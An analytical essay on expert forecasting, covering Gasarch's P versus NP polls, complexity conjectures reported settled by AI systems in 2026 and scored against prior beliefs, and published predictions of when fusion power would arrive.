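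In the 2019 poll, Gasarch also asked respondents to imagine three theorists knocking at three in the morning with news that the problem had been solved. Of the 89 people who answered, 72 still thought that P and NP differ, and 17 switched to equality. Gasarch was surprised that so few switched, and wrote in *My Answers to My P vs NP Poll* (2019) that he would switch himself. But switching requires a strong belief that inequality is hard to prove. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure of inequality should switch only if a sudden solution is more than nine times as likely if P equals NP as it is if they differ.

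### Dates that have passed

Of the 79 people who answered the date question in 2002, 17 named a year before 2020, and all of them were wrong. Charles Rackoff of the University of Toronto said 2004, and Juris Hartmanis of Cornell, who shared a Turing Award for founding the field of computational complexity, said 2012. Another 13 named a year in the 2020s, so if the problem is still open at the end of 2029, 30 of the 79 answers will have been wrong.

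The respondents did better as a group than the 17 failed forecasts suggest. If we read the spread of their answers as a rough probability, they gave a 22 per cent chance of a solution before 2020. The rate of 1 per cent a year that fitted past conjectures gives about 16 per cent for the same period. An event with a 22 per cent chance usually doesn't happen, so the lack of a solution doesn't count much against the group's forecast.

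When their predicted date passed, some forecasters set another just as far away. Michael Sipser, a complexity theorist at MIT, predicted in the mid-1970s that someone would solve the problem by the end of the century, and he bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold on it. He paid the bet, and in the first poll he predicted that a solution would take another 25 years. In the second, he asked Gasarch to reuse that answer but count the 25 years from the date of the new poll.

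Gasarch printed dated answers from eleven people, including himself, in both of the first two polls. The table gives their dates.

| | 2002 poll | 2012 poll |
|---|---|---|
| Busygin | 2010 | at least 100 years away |
| Immerman | 2017 | 2017–2034 |
| Pollett | 2020 | before 2020 |
| Zeilberger | 2020 | before 2030 |
| Sipser | about 2025 | about 2037 |
| Skiena | 2025 | 2052 |
| Barrington | 2030 | by 2040 |
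| Regan | 2030–2040 | 2030–2040 |
| Kruskal | 2036 | 2036 |
| Friedman | 2050 | 2030 |
| Gasarch | 2100 | 200 to 400 years away |

The median of these dates moved roughly eleven years, from 2025 to about 2036, in the ten years between the polls. The typical remaining time in this group was about 25 years in both polls, while in the full sample it rose by at least ten years, and probably by more. We would again expect this if the pessimism of 2012 came largely from new respondents, although the group is a small and unusual panel of eleven people whose answers Gasarch chose to print.

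Their averages also combine dates reached by very different reasoning. Steven Skiena of Stony Brook in effect used Gott's rule, doubling the problem's age to get 2052. Kruskal first reached 2036 in much the same way, and he noted in the second poll that the method would now give about 2056. Harvey Friedman, a logician at Ohio State, brought his date forward by twenty years without giving a reason.

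### Optimism after real progress

Theorists had been more hopeful in the mid-1980s. In his answer to the 2012 poll, Paul Beame of the University of Washington recalled a March 1986 *Science Digest* article that quoted Sipser and the mathematician Ron Graham as expecting the problem to be resolved by 2000. The article also quoted Graham as saying that a proof within three years would not surprise him. Jeff Hirst, a logician, remembered telling a colleague at about the same time that someone would solve the problem by 1990 "for sure".

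This optimism had a better basis than any rise in optimism in 2019. The article reported new results by Johan Håstad and David Barrington, and a theorem by Alexander Razborov about monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. Razborov had proved that such circuits must be enormous to solve certain problems in NP. It was reasonable to hope for a similar theorem about circuits with NOT gates, which would show that P and NP differ.

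It didn't, and in the 1990s Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason. They showed that a broad class of arguments of this kind cannot separate P from NP if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. By the 2002 poll, Razborov thought researchers still lacked "even the most basic understanding" of why the problem was hard. Opinion had shifted in the 1980s in response to real progress on an easier problem, but nobody could tell at the time how far that progress would carry over.

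Beame himself remained fairly hopeful. P versus NP was about 40 years old when he answered the second poll, and he gave even odds of a solution within another 40 years. He expected many small advances to bring the final result within reach.

### What kind of mathematics

Fewer people answered the question about methods, and their answers are the hardest to compare across polls. In 2002, 52 people named a technique, and 16 of them (31 per cent) said it would have to be new. In 2012, 65 of 77 people (84 per cent) expected new techniques or hard mathematics. In 2019, about 40 of 93 did (43 per cent).

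Gasarch changed the categories between polls, so these figures may not show that theorists lost faith in existing tools and then regained it. In 2002 he counted new techniques separately from existing branches of mathematics that theorists rarely use, such as higher cohomology. In 2012 he combined new techniques with hard mathematics. Combining the two 2002 groups raises that year's figure from 31 per cent to 50 per cent. He also reported the 2012 result differently in his 2019 column, as 63 of 71 people.

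A similar problem affects what would otherwise be the most interesting change, because the 2002 and 2012 figures were obtained differently. In 2002 Gasarch subtracted the people who said "new" from the total, and was surprised that this left 36 who thought the technique was already known and only the way to apply it was missing. In 2012 just 5 people said explicitly that the known techniques were enough. The drop might mean that a decade of failed attempts had discouraged the field, but it might also reflect the different ways of counting.

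The respondents' comments are more useful than the vote counts. Scott Aaronson, then at MIT, wrote in 2012 that a proof would need many "yellow books", meaning advanced mathematics textbooks, including some that nobody had written yet. A recent theorem by Ryan Williams had taken sophisticated techniques just to separate a very large class of problems from a very weak kind of circuit, and Aaronson argued that separating P from NP would need far more. Beame disagreed about the yellow books and thought deep new results in traditional mathematics would be neither necessary nor especially useful.

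One specific programme, geometric complexity theory, did attract support. Its researchers try to translate the problem into questions about symmetry and the geometry of polynomial equations. Ketan Mulmuley helped to found it. Eleven people named it in 2012 and nobody did in 2019, although Gasarch thought eight people that year had alluded to it.

### Opinion and status in 2026

In the first poll, Fortnow guessed 2050 but added that a solution might come in 5 years or in 500. In the second he said it would take "an unpredictably long time", and in the third he said 50 years. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, June 2026), he wrote that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, whether by people, machines or both together.

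Fortnow was responding to a run of successes by AI systems, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. He called this impressive but pointed out that AI had failed on hundreds of problems for each one it had solved. He also saw a huge gap between Erdős's conjectures and the Clay Institute's prize problems.

Fortnow's main argument was that a proof that P and NP differ has to rule out every possible fast algorithm, including ones that don't resemble a search. He gave the example of a bizarre procedure for deciding whether a network contains a large group of points that are all linked to one another. It computes a list of numbers from the network's table of links and checks whether two of them, in prime-numbered positions, are far enough apart. The procedure doesn't work, but a proof would have to exclude it along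 with infinitely many others. According to Fortnow, the only general way to handle fast algorithms is to simulate them, and theorists already know that simulation can't settle the question, so he saw no viable approach.

A reader objected that the number of algorithms can't be the difficulty, because infinitely many algorithms might also decide whether a given program will ever stop, and a simple proof shows that none of them works. Another reader replied that this proof rules out algorithms however long they take, whereas P versus NP is about what algorithms can do within a time limit, and limits of that kind are much harder to prove. The exchange doesn't refute Fortnow's conclusion, but it makes the failure of known methods a stronger reason for it than the number of algorithms.

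Some of his other arguments were soon out of date. He had advised against attempting a formal proof in Lean, because he couldn't get an AI system to fully prove even a trivial fact about P in it. In October OpenAI released what it claimed was a Lean proof of a major result about whether randomness saves memory. The gap between Erdős's problems and the Clay problems also looked smaller by 4 November, when Fortnow referred to a computer-generated, formalised proof for Navier–Stokes, another Clay problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

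Fortnow did not change his mind about P versus NP. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts. The next day, in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), he wrote that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades, but that none of them brought P versus NP any closer to being settled. By November, after OpenAI had also claimed to refute the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, Fortnow had given up predicting what AI would prove next. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he still thought that P versus NP needed new techniques that AI would not find on its own.

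That was before the AI companies' claims of late November, after which Aaronson felt a proof might not be far off. As of early December 2026, P versus NP itself still had no accepted proof in either direction.

By 2012 Gerhard Woeginger, a computer scientist who kept a list, had collected links to more than eighty papers that claimed to settle P versus NP. Publication in a journal does not guarantee that a proof is correct. In 2025 *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to prove that P does not equal NP. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article fell far short of a proof because it made an unjustified assumption about all possible algorithms. Computational Complexity (2025) published their call for the journal to withdraw the article, and later linked to a reply from the article's authors without endorsing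 it.

Gasarch wrote in 2019 that he might run another poll in ten years if the problem was still open. He and Fortnow had not announced one on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, by 19 November 2026. Without a new poll, we don't know whether most theorists now share Aaronson's view or Fortnow's.

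## Settled conjectures: how often the expected answer was right

P versus NP is still open, so nobody knows whether the large majority who expect P ≠ NP are right. Some other questions on which theorists clearly favoured one answer have since been settled. Several of the favoured answers were wrong, including some that were disproved in 2026.

### Majorities that were wrong before

In his introduction to Gasarch's second poll, Lane Hemaspaandra listed four things that most theorists had believed earlier in his career. Researchers had since disproved three of them.

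The conjecture that NL ≠ coNL turned out to be false. It concerns programs that are allowed to guess but have very little memory, a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Such a program can confirm that a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets by guessing the route one step at a time. Most theorists thought it could not confirm that no route exists, but Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi each showed that it can do so by counting the reachable points.

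Another was about interactive proofs, in which a computer with limited time questions an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover and uses random choices to detect false answers. Hemaspaandra recalled that theorists did not give this method a "snowball's chance" of handling everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Adi Shamir proved that it handles all of them.

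Theorists also thought the polynomial hierarchy had no simple relation to counting. The hierarchy extends NP to questions that alternate "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times, such as whether a player can win in three turns whatever the opponent does. Seinosuke Toda showed that a computer could answer all such questions quickly if it had a device that counts the solutions to NP problems.

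The fourth belief was that P ≠ BPP, meaning that some problems have a fast algorithm that tosses coins but no fast algorithm that doesn't. Majority opinion has since reversed because of related theorems, although nobody has settled the question. Most of those who answered Gasarch's side question about randomised algorithms in 2012 and 2019 thought that coin tosses could be eliminated. Eric Allender of Rutgers University explained in 2012 that he thought some problems solvable in exponential time need exponentially large circuits, which theorists had proved would make P and BPP equal.

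The three disproofs date from the late 1980s and about 1990. Each used a method that others had missed to show that a type of computation was more powerful than theorists had thought. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in 2018 that the field had seen no surprises at that level since the early 1990s. He named three later results with surprising proofs, including a fast test for whether a number is prime, but wrote that each theorem itself "surprised no one".

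*Guess Which Way?* (Lipton, 2024) gives an example of a correct majority from outside the field. Most people expected the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map, to be true. Lipton's example of a wrong guess, Fermat's Last Theorem, is less convincing. He describes how mathematicians worked out what would follow if it were false, but that was a step towards the proof and doesn't show that anyone expected a counterexample. Lipton also thought it unclear which way to guess on the Riemann hypothesis, though one reader replied that he knew of no expert who doubted it. The Lean-checked proof of November 2026 showed that the hypothesis is true, as that reader would have expected.

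### Graph isomorphism and factoring

Gasarch also polled theorists on problems for which they had no overwhelming favourite answer. One was graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. In 2012, 14 of the 21 people who commented on it thought it was in P.

In 2015, László Babai of the University of Chicago announced an algorithm for graph isomorphism that was far faster than the previous best. It is quasi-polynomial, which means that its running time is bounded by a power of n, the number of vertices, that grows very slowly with n. In a polynomial algorithm, that power would be fixed. The share of people who put the problem in P fell from 67 per cent to 48 per cent (52 of 108) in the 2019 poll, even though Babai's result should have made them more confident that a polynomial algorithm exists.

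In 2012 people wrote about graph isomorphism only if they chose to, so they had probably thought about it, but in 2019 every respondent saw the question on the web form. Among the people whom Gasarch counted as experts in 2019, 70 per cent chose P, almost the same share as among the volunteers of 2012. If there were about 13 experts and all of them answered, about 9 chose P, which leaves 43 of the other 95 respondents, or 45 per cent. Most of the fall could therefore come from the change in who answered. Chance may also have contributed, since two random samples of these sizes would differ by this much about one time in eight even if opinion had not changed.

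Babai's theorem is also consistent with graph isomorphism not being in P. Two people in 2012 had expected a quasi-polynomial algorithm to be the best possible, and Gasarch counted their answers as "not in P". Someone who held that view in 2019 could have seen Babai's result as confirmation.

Of the 21 people who commented in 2012 on factoring, the problem of finding the prime numbers that divide a large number, eight thought that it was in P and 13 thought that it was not. Even the majority were not very sure. Aaronson put factoring outside P, but with much less conviction than he had about P versus NP, and Allender said that a fast algorithm would not shock him. Widely used encryption depends on factoring being hard, and the mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 notably included no cryptography. By late November Aaronson was nearly certain that the AI companies had unpublished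 results on cryptography, but he did not know what they were.

### A belief that limited the search

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A scaled square grid gives somewhat more than n such pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. Mathematicians widely believed this for 80 years. An AI system disproved it in May 2026, so for some δ above zero there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

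The mathematician Wood has pointed out that belief in a conjecture limits the search for counterexamples. People who think a statement is true try to prove it, and if nobody is looking for a counterexample, not having found one is weak evidence that the statement is true. To an outsider, though, the absence of a known counterexample looks the same whether people spent decades searching or never searched. A near-unanimous poll may therefore be partly the result of earlier agreement.

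Some theorists guard against this. Hemaspaandra recalled that someone, he believed John Hopcroft, told students to spend Friday afternoons trying to prove P = NP, however sure they were that it was false. András Salamon told Gasarch in the 2019 poll that he aimed to spend one working day in ten exploring what would follow if P = NP. An AI system can work on both sides of a question with little extra effort, which may be one reason why several widely held beliefs were overturned in the same year.

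### The conjectures settled in October and November 2026

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) counted 372 major results among them and recorded prior expectations for some of them. Nobody had seriously doubted that L = BPL, the version of P = BPP for programs with very little memory. In the 2012 poll, David Barrington had predicted that theorists would prove a slightly weaker form of it by 2020. He was right that it would be proved, but his date was six years too early.

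In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed the unitary synthesis problem, which asks whether a quantum computer could carry out every possible quantum operation quickly if it could consult a suitable table of ordinary yes-or-no answers. According to Aaronson, most people expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI claims in its manuscript that the answer is yes. The manuscript gives no efficient way to build the table.

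The best-known result in the release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose you have a long list of equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns modulo a prime, and you know that some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of them. The conjecture is that even finding values that satisfy 1 per cent is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. If this is true, the best known approximation methods for many other problems can't be improved.

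Opinion on this conjecture was divided. In the 2012 poll, Paul Beame predicted that within a decade someone would find a quasi-polynomial algorithm that beat the conjectured limits. This would have refuted the conjecture, unless every problem in NP also had a quasi-polynomial algorithm. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, never doubted it, but her husband, Aaronson, wrote that many of her colleagues did. Gasarch didn't ask about it in his main questions, so we can't say which side had the majority.

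The exponential time hypothesis is a clearer reversal. It is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no variables can satisfy a set of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. Better algorithms reduce the base below 2, but the hypothesis says that they cannot bring it arbitrarily close to 1. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it around 25 years ago. On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it.

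Nobody seems to have polled theorists on this hypothesis, and its popularity as an assumption doesn't show that they believe it. An abstract for the Institute for Advanced Study's *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems* notes that hypotheses of this kind have many consequences whether they are true or false, so a researcher can work on them while undecided. But in the 2012 poll, Daniel Apon expected a proof that satisfiability requires "strongly exponential time", and Boaz Barak wrote that it "almost certainly requires exponential time". Paturi told AFP that his first reaction to the refutation was surprise (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

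The new algorithm is only a little faster. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gave its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n). If we ignore constants, the exponent is smaller than n by a factor of 2.6 for a thousand variables and 3.7 for a million. That is enough to refute the hypothesis, but the running time is still far from polynomial.

Two older conjectures about algorithm speed failed by even smaller margins. For about half a century, theorists had conjectured that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers, takes roughly n² steps. On 5 October Josh Alman and Virginia Williams posted an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992, based on an idea from an Anthropic model. Again ignoring constants, this would save less than 2 per cent of the work on a list of a billion numbers. They also posted an algorithm that narrowly beats the conjectured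 limit for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

These results help show how much weight to give a failure to find fast algorithms. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argued that science can have too much scepticism, and that theorists won't learn about computation any faster by ignoring all evidence short of a proof. That is a good argument in the case of P ≠ NP, where a counterexample would have to be a dramatic improvement that decades of searching had missed. The same decades of searching were much weaker evidence that nobody could slightly reduce the exponent for 3SUM.

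Matrix multiplication was a surprise in the opposite direction, because theorists had been too optimistic about algorithms. The fastest known method had cut the number of steps from n³ to about n^2.37, and many of Aaronson's colleagues were extremely confident that the exponent could be brought arbitrarily close to 2. Aaronson was sceptical, because he saw no strong argument on either side. On 24 November, OpenAI claimed that the exponent is exactly 9/4. It argues that any faster method would allow circuits for checking that several lists contain no repeated entries to be smaller than their known minimum size.

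The majority view fared better on other problems that autumn. In 2009, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured a statement about polynomials which implies that quantum computers have no very large advantage on most inputs to a certain type of yes-or-no problem. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an AI system had proved the conjecture, and wrote that most people had not believed in such an advantage anyway. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP also supported the expected answer. They concern the permanent, a sum over the entries of a square table of numbers that differs only in its plus and minus signs from the determinant, which is easy to compute. Aaronson reported that, according to the two proofs, the permanent requires circuits that grow faster than any polynomial, although neither proof shows that the growth is exponential.

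### Scoring Ryan Williams's probabilities

Most of these beliefs were stated without probabilities, so it is hard to say how wrong the believers were. *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2019), by Ryan Williams of MIT, is an exception. It gives his personal probabilities for more than a dozen open statements, including 80 per cent for P ≠ NP. Fortnow, who read the article before publication, thought that figure should be nearly 100 per cent.

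If the proofs of 2026 are correct, at least four statements on Williams's list are now settled. The first is the exponential time hypothesis. The second is its strong form, which Williams's *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* defines by letting the conditions involve more than three variables. Under the strong form, no method stays clearly faster than trying all 2^n combinations as the conditions get longer. The third is that the same holds for showing that a formula has no solution, even for a computer given the most helpful hint possible. The fourth is L ≠ RL, the statement that coin tosses help programs with very little memory.

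| Statement | Williams's probability | Outcome if the proofs hold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential time hypothesis | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Strong form | 25% | False | 0.06 |
| Strong form, with hints | 15% | False | 0.02 |
| L ≠ RL | 5% | False | 0.00 |

Williams's average score is 0.14. A forecaster who correctly assigns an outcome probability π should expect to score π(1 − π), which is also the quantity Augenblick and Rabin use for uncertainty. For these four probabilities, that expected score also averages 0.14, so Williams did about as well as he should have expected. The test is weak because the first three outcomes all follow from the same algorithm, so he effectively had only two chances to be wrong.

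Williams told AFP that he was on record as a prominent sceptic of the exponential time hypothesis and felt vindicated, but he had still thought it more likely to be true than false. Someone who had given it 95 per cent would have scored 0.90 on that question, nearly twice as bad as Williams's 0.49.

### How far others have checked the proofs

All of these scores depend on AI-written proofs that few people have had time to read. Even after Lean has checked a proof, independent reviewers need to decide whether the formal statement is the right one, and whether they understand and agree with the argument. Specialists accept the result later, when they start to rely on it in their own work.

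The formal version of a result can be weaker than the one in the manuscript. For the exponential time hypothesis, Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reported that the Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in OpenAI's article, though still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. The gap is wider for matrix multiplication. The Lean proof leaves out methods that use division, which OpenAI's article covers, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). As of 25 November nobody had announced an independent review, and OpenAI warned that its mathematical manuscripts still needed checking.

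Many results in the October release had no Lean proof. OpenAI withdrew a manuscript on the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, because of a sign error. The manuscript had claimed only partial progress, so the withdrawal doesn't change how any majority belief is scored. The error shows why an unformalised manuscript like this one should count for less than one that a computer has checked.

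Mathematicians also announce proofs that contain errors. Harald Helfgott found an error in Babai's graph isomorphism proof more than a year after its announcement, and Babai repaired the error within days. A proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture failed in 2019.

Independent review has perhaps gone furthest for the Unique Games Conjecture. Dor Minzer, an expert on the conjecture at MIT, heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, and Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own. The manuscript and the Lean proof came out on 6 October, but Moshkovitz found the manuscript so badly written that she needed an AI system's help to read it. She complained that it cited earlier work without explaining how that work could apply, when existing theorems seemed to rule this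 out.

She then studied it for several weeks with Khot, Minzer, Johan Håstad and others. By the end of October she had given two talks on it in Berkeley and could identify the main new idea, a way of encoding information that she called "Hadamard with a noise test". Her next talk was still titled "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)".

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams agreed to organise a review of OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reported that OpenAI's model had found the proof on 16 October and that the company had checked it in Lean the next day. The three theorists wrote that their involvement should not be taken as certification. They asked for all the raw data, which OpenAI agreed to publish. A day before the announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended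 that companies not choose reviewers in advance like this, because it gives some researchers earlier access than others.

Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need to be re-examined, depending on the outcome, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

Specialists disagree about what to assume in the meantime. In late November Aaronson wrote that he now takes any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic to be correct unless he hears otherwise. Fortnow and Gasarch began a post on 1 November by saying they would assume the recent proofs were correct, a weaker commitment. On 3 December Eurasia Review still described the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis as a claim.

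### The record so far, and why it is not a success rate

The table shows whether the more common belief in each of these cases was right or wrong, assuming that the proofs in the 2026 cases hold.

| Common belief | Source for the belief | Outcome | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL ≠ coNL | Hemaspaandra | Wrong | Accepted |
| Interactive proofs can't handle PSPACE | Hemaspaandra | Wrong | Accepted |
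| The polynomial hierarchy has no simple relation to counting | Hemaspaandra | Wrong | Accepted |
| Four colours are enough for any flat map | Lipton | Right | Accepted |
| Erdős's limit on unit distances | Long-standing consensus | Wrong | Fortnow treated it as disproved by June |
| L = BPL | Aaronson | Right | OpenAI manuscript |
| Unitary synthesis is impossible | Aaronson | Wrong | OpenAI manuscript |
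| 3SUM takes about n² steps | Aaronson | Wrong | Preprint by Alman and Williams |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Opinion divided | True | Lean check; experts studying the proof |
| Exponential time hypothesis | Widely used assumption | Wrong | Lean check of a slower algorithm; review organised |
| No very large quantum advantage on most inputs | Aaronson | Right | AI proof announced in November |
| VP ≠ VNP | Aaronson | Right | Lean check; no full human review on record |
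| Matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | Aaronson's colleagues | Wrong | Lean check of a narrower statement |

The common belief was wrong in eight of the twelve cases that had one. This doesn't show that experts are usually wrong about open problems, because people remember these cases for being surprising. Hemaspaandra chose his examples to show that the field's intuition can fail. Adding the three unsurprising theorems that Fortnow named in 2018 would change the count to eight wrong out of fifteen. Mathematicians also prove many expected results each year that nobody includes in lists like this.

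Another bias would remain even if nobody forgot anything. Researchers in this field often conjecture that no fast algorithm exists for a particular problem. One fast algorithm is enough to refute such a conjecture, but a proof has to rule out every possible one, so false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones.

Suppose experts believe 100 such conjectures, of which 90 are true. Over a few decades, researchers might refute 5 of the 10 false ones but prove only 5 of the 90 true ones. Half of the settled conjectures would then have turned out false, even though the experts were right about 90 of the 100. This bias is a reason not to let the exponential time hypothesis lower one's confidence in P ≠ NP too much. The lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the permanent that AI companies announced in November may mean that the bias is weakening.

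The AI results are also a selected sample, but we know more than usual about how they were selected. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 problems, with around three hours of computing for each, and solved roughly a tenth of them. The model did not solve P versus NP or P versus BPP, which he thought was "surely not for lack of trying". The solved problems were presumably the easiest ones for this model, and they might be the ones where mathematicians had overlooked something.

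Even so, the release would allow a much better test than any list of memorable surprises. Someone could look up what specialists had written before 2026 about the problem behind each of the 372 results, and count how often they had expected the right answer. Nobody polled specialists on most of the problems, so the count would have to rely on how authors worded their conjectures. Gasarch's side questions and Williams's probabilities are rare exceptions, because both were published years before anyone knew the answers.

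## Published predictions: when fusion power was expected

Fusion researchers have been predicting when they will solve their problem for longer than complexity theorists have. A few of these predictions come from Delphi panels, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their estimates, but most come from articles, government plans and company announcements. In February 1968 David Rose of MIT told *Science News* that full-scale development of fusion power could begin within five years, and that it might take another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid. His longest estimate implied that fusion plants would supply electricity by 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* revisited the prediction in 2018 and reported that even optimists expected the first plants no sooner than 2040. Over those fifty years, the expected wait had gone from at most 35 years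 to at least 22.

### Forty-five publications

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that estimated how far off fusion was. They searched for phrases such as "years away", read the texts they found and recorded each estimate, using the midpoint when an author gave a range. Their table has 23 estimates for the first delivery of fusion power to a grid, which a demonstration plant could achieve, and 26 for the first commercial plant.

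Takeda and his colleagues fitted a straight line and a curve to each set of predictions. The curve for first power is a parabola that peaks in 2006, at a predicted wait of 29.2 years. The curve for commercial power peaks in 2001, at 53 years. They then read the first curve at ten-year steps and concluded that the saying "fusion is always 30 years away" was wrong, "technically speaking". The last column of the table adds each predicted wait to its starting year to give the year fusion was expected.

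| Year | Fitted wait for first power | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

The first of these dates has passed without a fusion plant. Between 1992 and 2012 the implied date slipped by about 29 years, and then it stopped slipping. The decade after 2012 is the best evidence for the paper's claim, because researchers seem to have kept to the same date throughout. But over the full thirty years, the predicted wait fell by only a year and a half. Predicting the same wait each time can be reasonable, as in the constant-rate model, but it isn't a sign of progress.

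### Testing the trend

The straight lines give the paper's claim little support. They fall by 2.5 years per decade for first power and 4.3 for a commercial plant. (One sentence in the paper swaps these two slopes, but the regression table and the following sentence agree on them.) With no trend, slopes this steep would still turn up about one time in five for first power (p = 0.21) and one time in six for a commercial plant (p = 0.17). Even if the trends are real and continue, the wait will not reach zero until about 2105 for first power and 2100 for a commercial plant.

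The curves fit better, with p values of 0.017 and 0.004, so estimates probably did lengthen and then shorten. A parabola of this shape always falls faster and faster after its peak, so the fit by itself doesn't support Takeda and colleagues' further claim that progress is "accelerating". Extended in the same way as the lines, the parabola reaches zero in about 2031, nine years before the date implied by its value for 2022.

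Before 2000, the curve rests on only one estimate of first power, a 1989 remark that fusion was "10 or 20 years away". A parabola fitted without that remark would still give about 18 years for 1992, but only because parabolas are symmetrical and the estimates fell after 2006. The curve's figure of 19.3 years for 1992 is therefore very weak evidence of what researchers thought at the time.

Leaving out that remark also helps the paper's case. The 22 estimates since 2000 of how long first power will take fall by 5.7 years per decade, and a slope like that would arise by chance only about one time in sixty. But the predicted date still moves later by more than four years every decade.

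Many of these estimates are not separate pieces of evidence, although the calculations treat them that way. Eleven of the 26 commercial estimates are versions of the joke that fusion is always some number of years away. One is from a physicist who wrote that fusion had been 50 years away since he was a boy, and another is from a 2011 book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. Both are counted as predictions of 50 years. A third comes from a chapter that Takeda co-wrote in 2018, which mentioned the "longstanding quip" that fusion is always 30 years away.

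Takeda and his colleagues assumed that authors who repeat the number in the joke share the sentiment behind it. But that number has changed, from 25 or 30 years in 1986 to 50 from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018. The commercial curve therefore partly reflects changes in the joke. If we drop these eleven entries, the straight line through the other 15 is steeper, at about 6 years per decade. However, the chance of getting such a slope without any trend rises to 23 per cent.

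Other entries have similar problems. A book by McCracken and Stott predicted fusion electricity on the grid "within 30 years" in 2005 and again in 2012, so its date moved seven years later with no sign of a new calculation. One entry for first power is about a burning plasma, which mostly heats itself and can be achieved in an experiment that makes no electricity. Another describes firms that hoped to sell reactors in the early 2030s, about ten years away, but the table lists 19 years, an error that works against the paper's conclusion.

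The people making the estimates changed as well. Many of the older remarks come from national laboratories and academic journals, while some of those from 2021 and 2022 come from magazine articles about start-ups. Some of the shortening may therefore be a composition effect, which probably also explains much of the movement in the P versus NP polls.

Takeda repeated his result in Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always ’10 Years Away’?* in May 2026, where he also said he had co-founded the fusion company Kyoto Fusioneering. He said scientists "now" believe fusion is 17.8 years away, but that was the fitted figure for 2022. Quoting it as current in 2026 moves the expected date from 2040 to 2044 without any new forecast.

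### A date for every budget

In its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), ERDA, the US government's energy research agency, tried to avoid giving a single date for fusion power by setting out five programmes, which it called Logics. They differed mainly in how much money the government would provide and how quickly. Four led to a demonstration reactor, but the cheapest might never lead to one.

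| Programme | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978, in billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level-of-effort research | Perhaps never | – |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | 16.2 |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| V. Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | 20.1 |

A slow programme would have cost slightly more in total than a fairly fast one, because the government would have had to run laboratories for longer. The agency's planners listed physics and engineering results alongside funding as things that would set the pace. Even with the money for Logic III, they expected the reactor to slip from 1998 to 2004 if poor results in 1979 made them put off choosing the next machine.

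This forecast is more useful than Rose's because it includes the conditions for each date. It is also much harder to prove wrong. If the government doesn't fund Logic III, we can't tell from the lack of a reactor in 1998 whether the planners judged the physics correctly.

### ITER's schedules

The governments of about 35 countries have committed to ITER, a very large experimental reactor under construction in southern France. It is meant to hold hot fuel in a magnetic field and reach a gain well above 1. It will not supply electricity, but European plans for a demonstration plant depend on what engineers learn from it.

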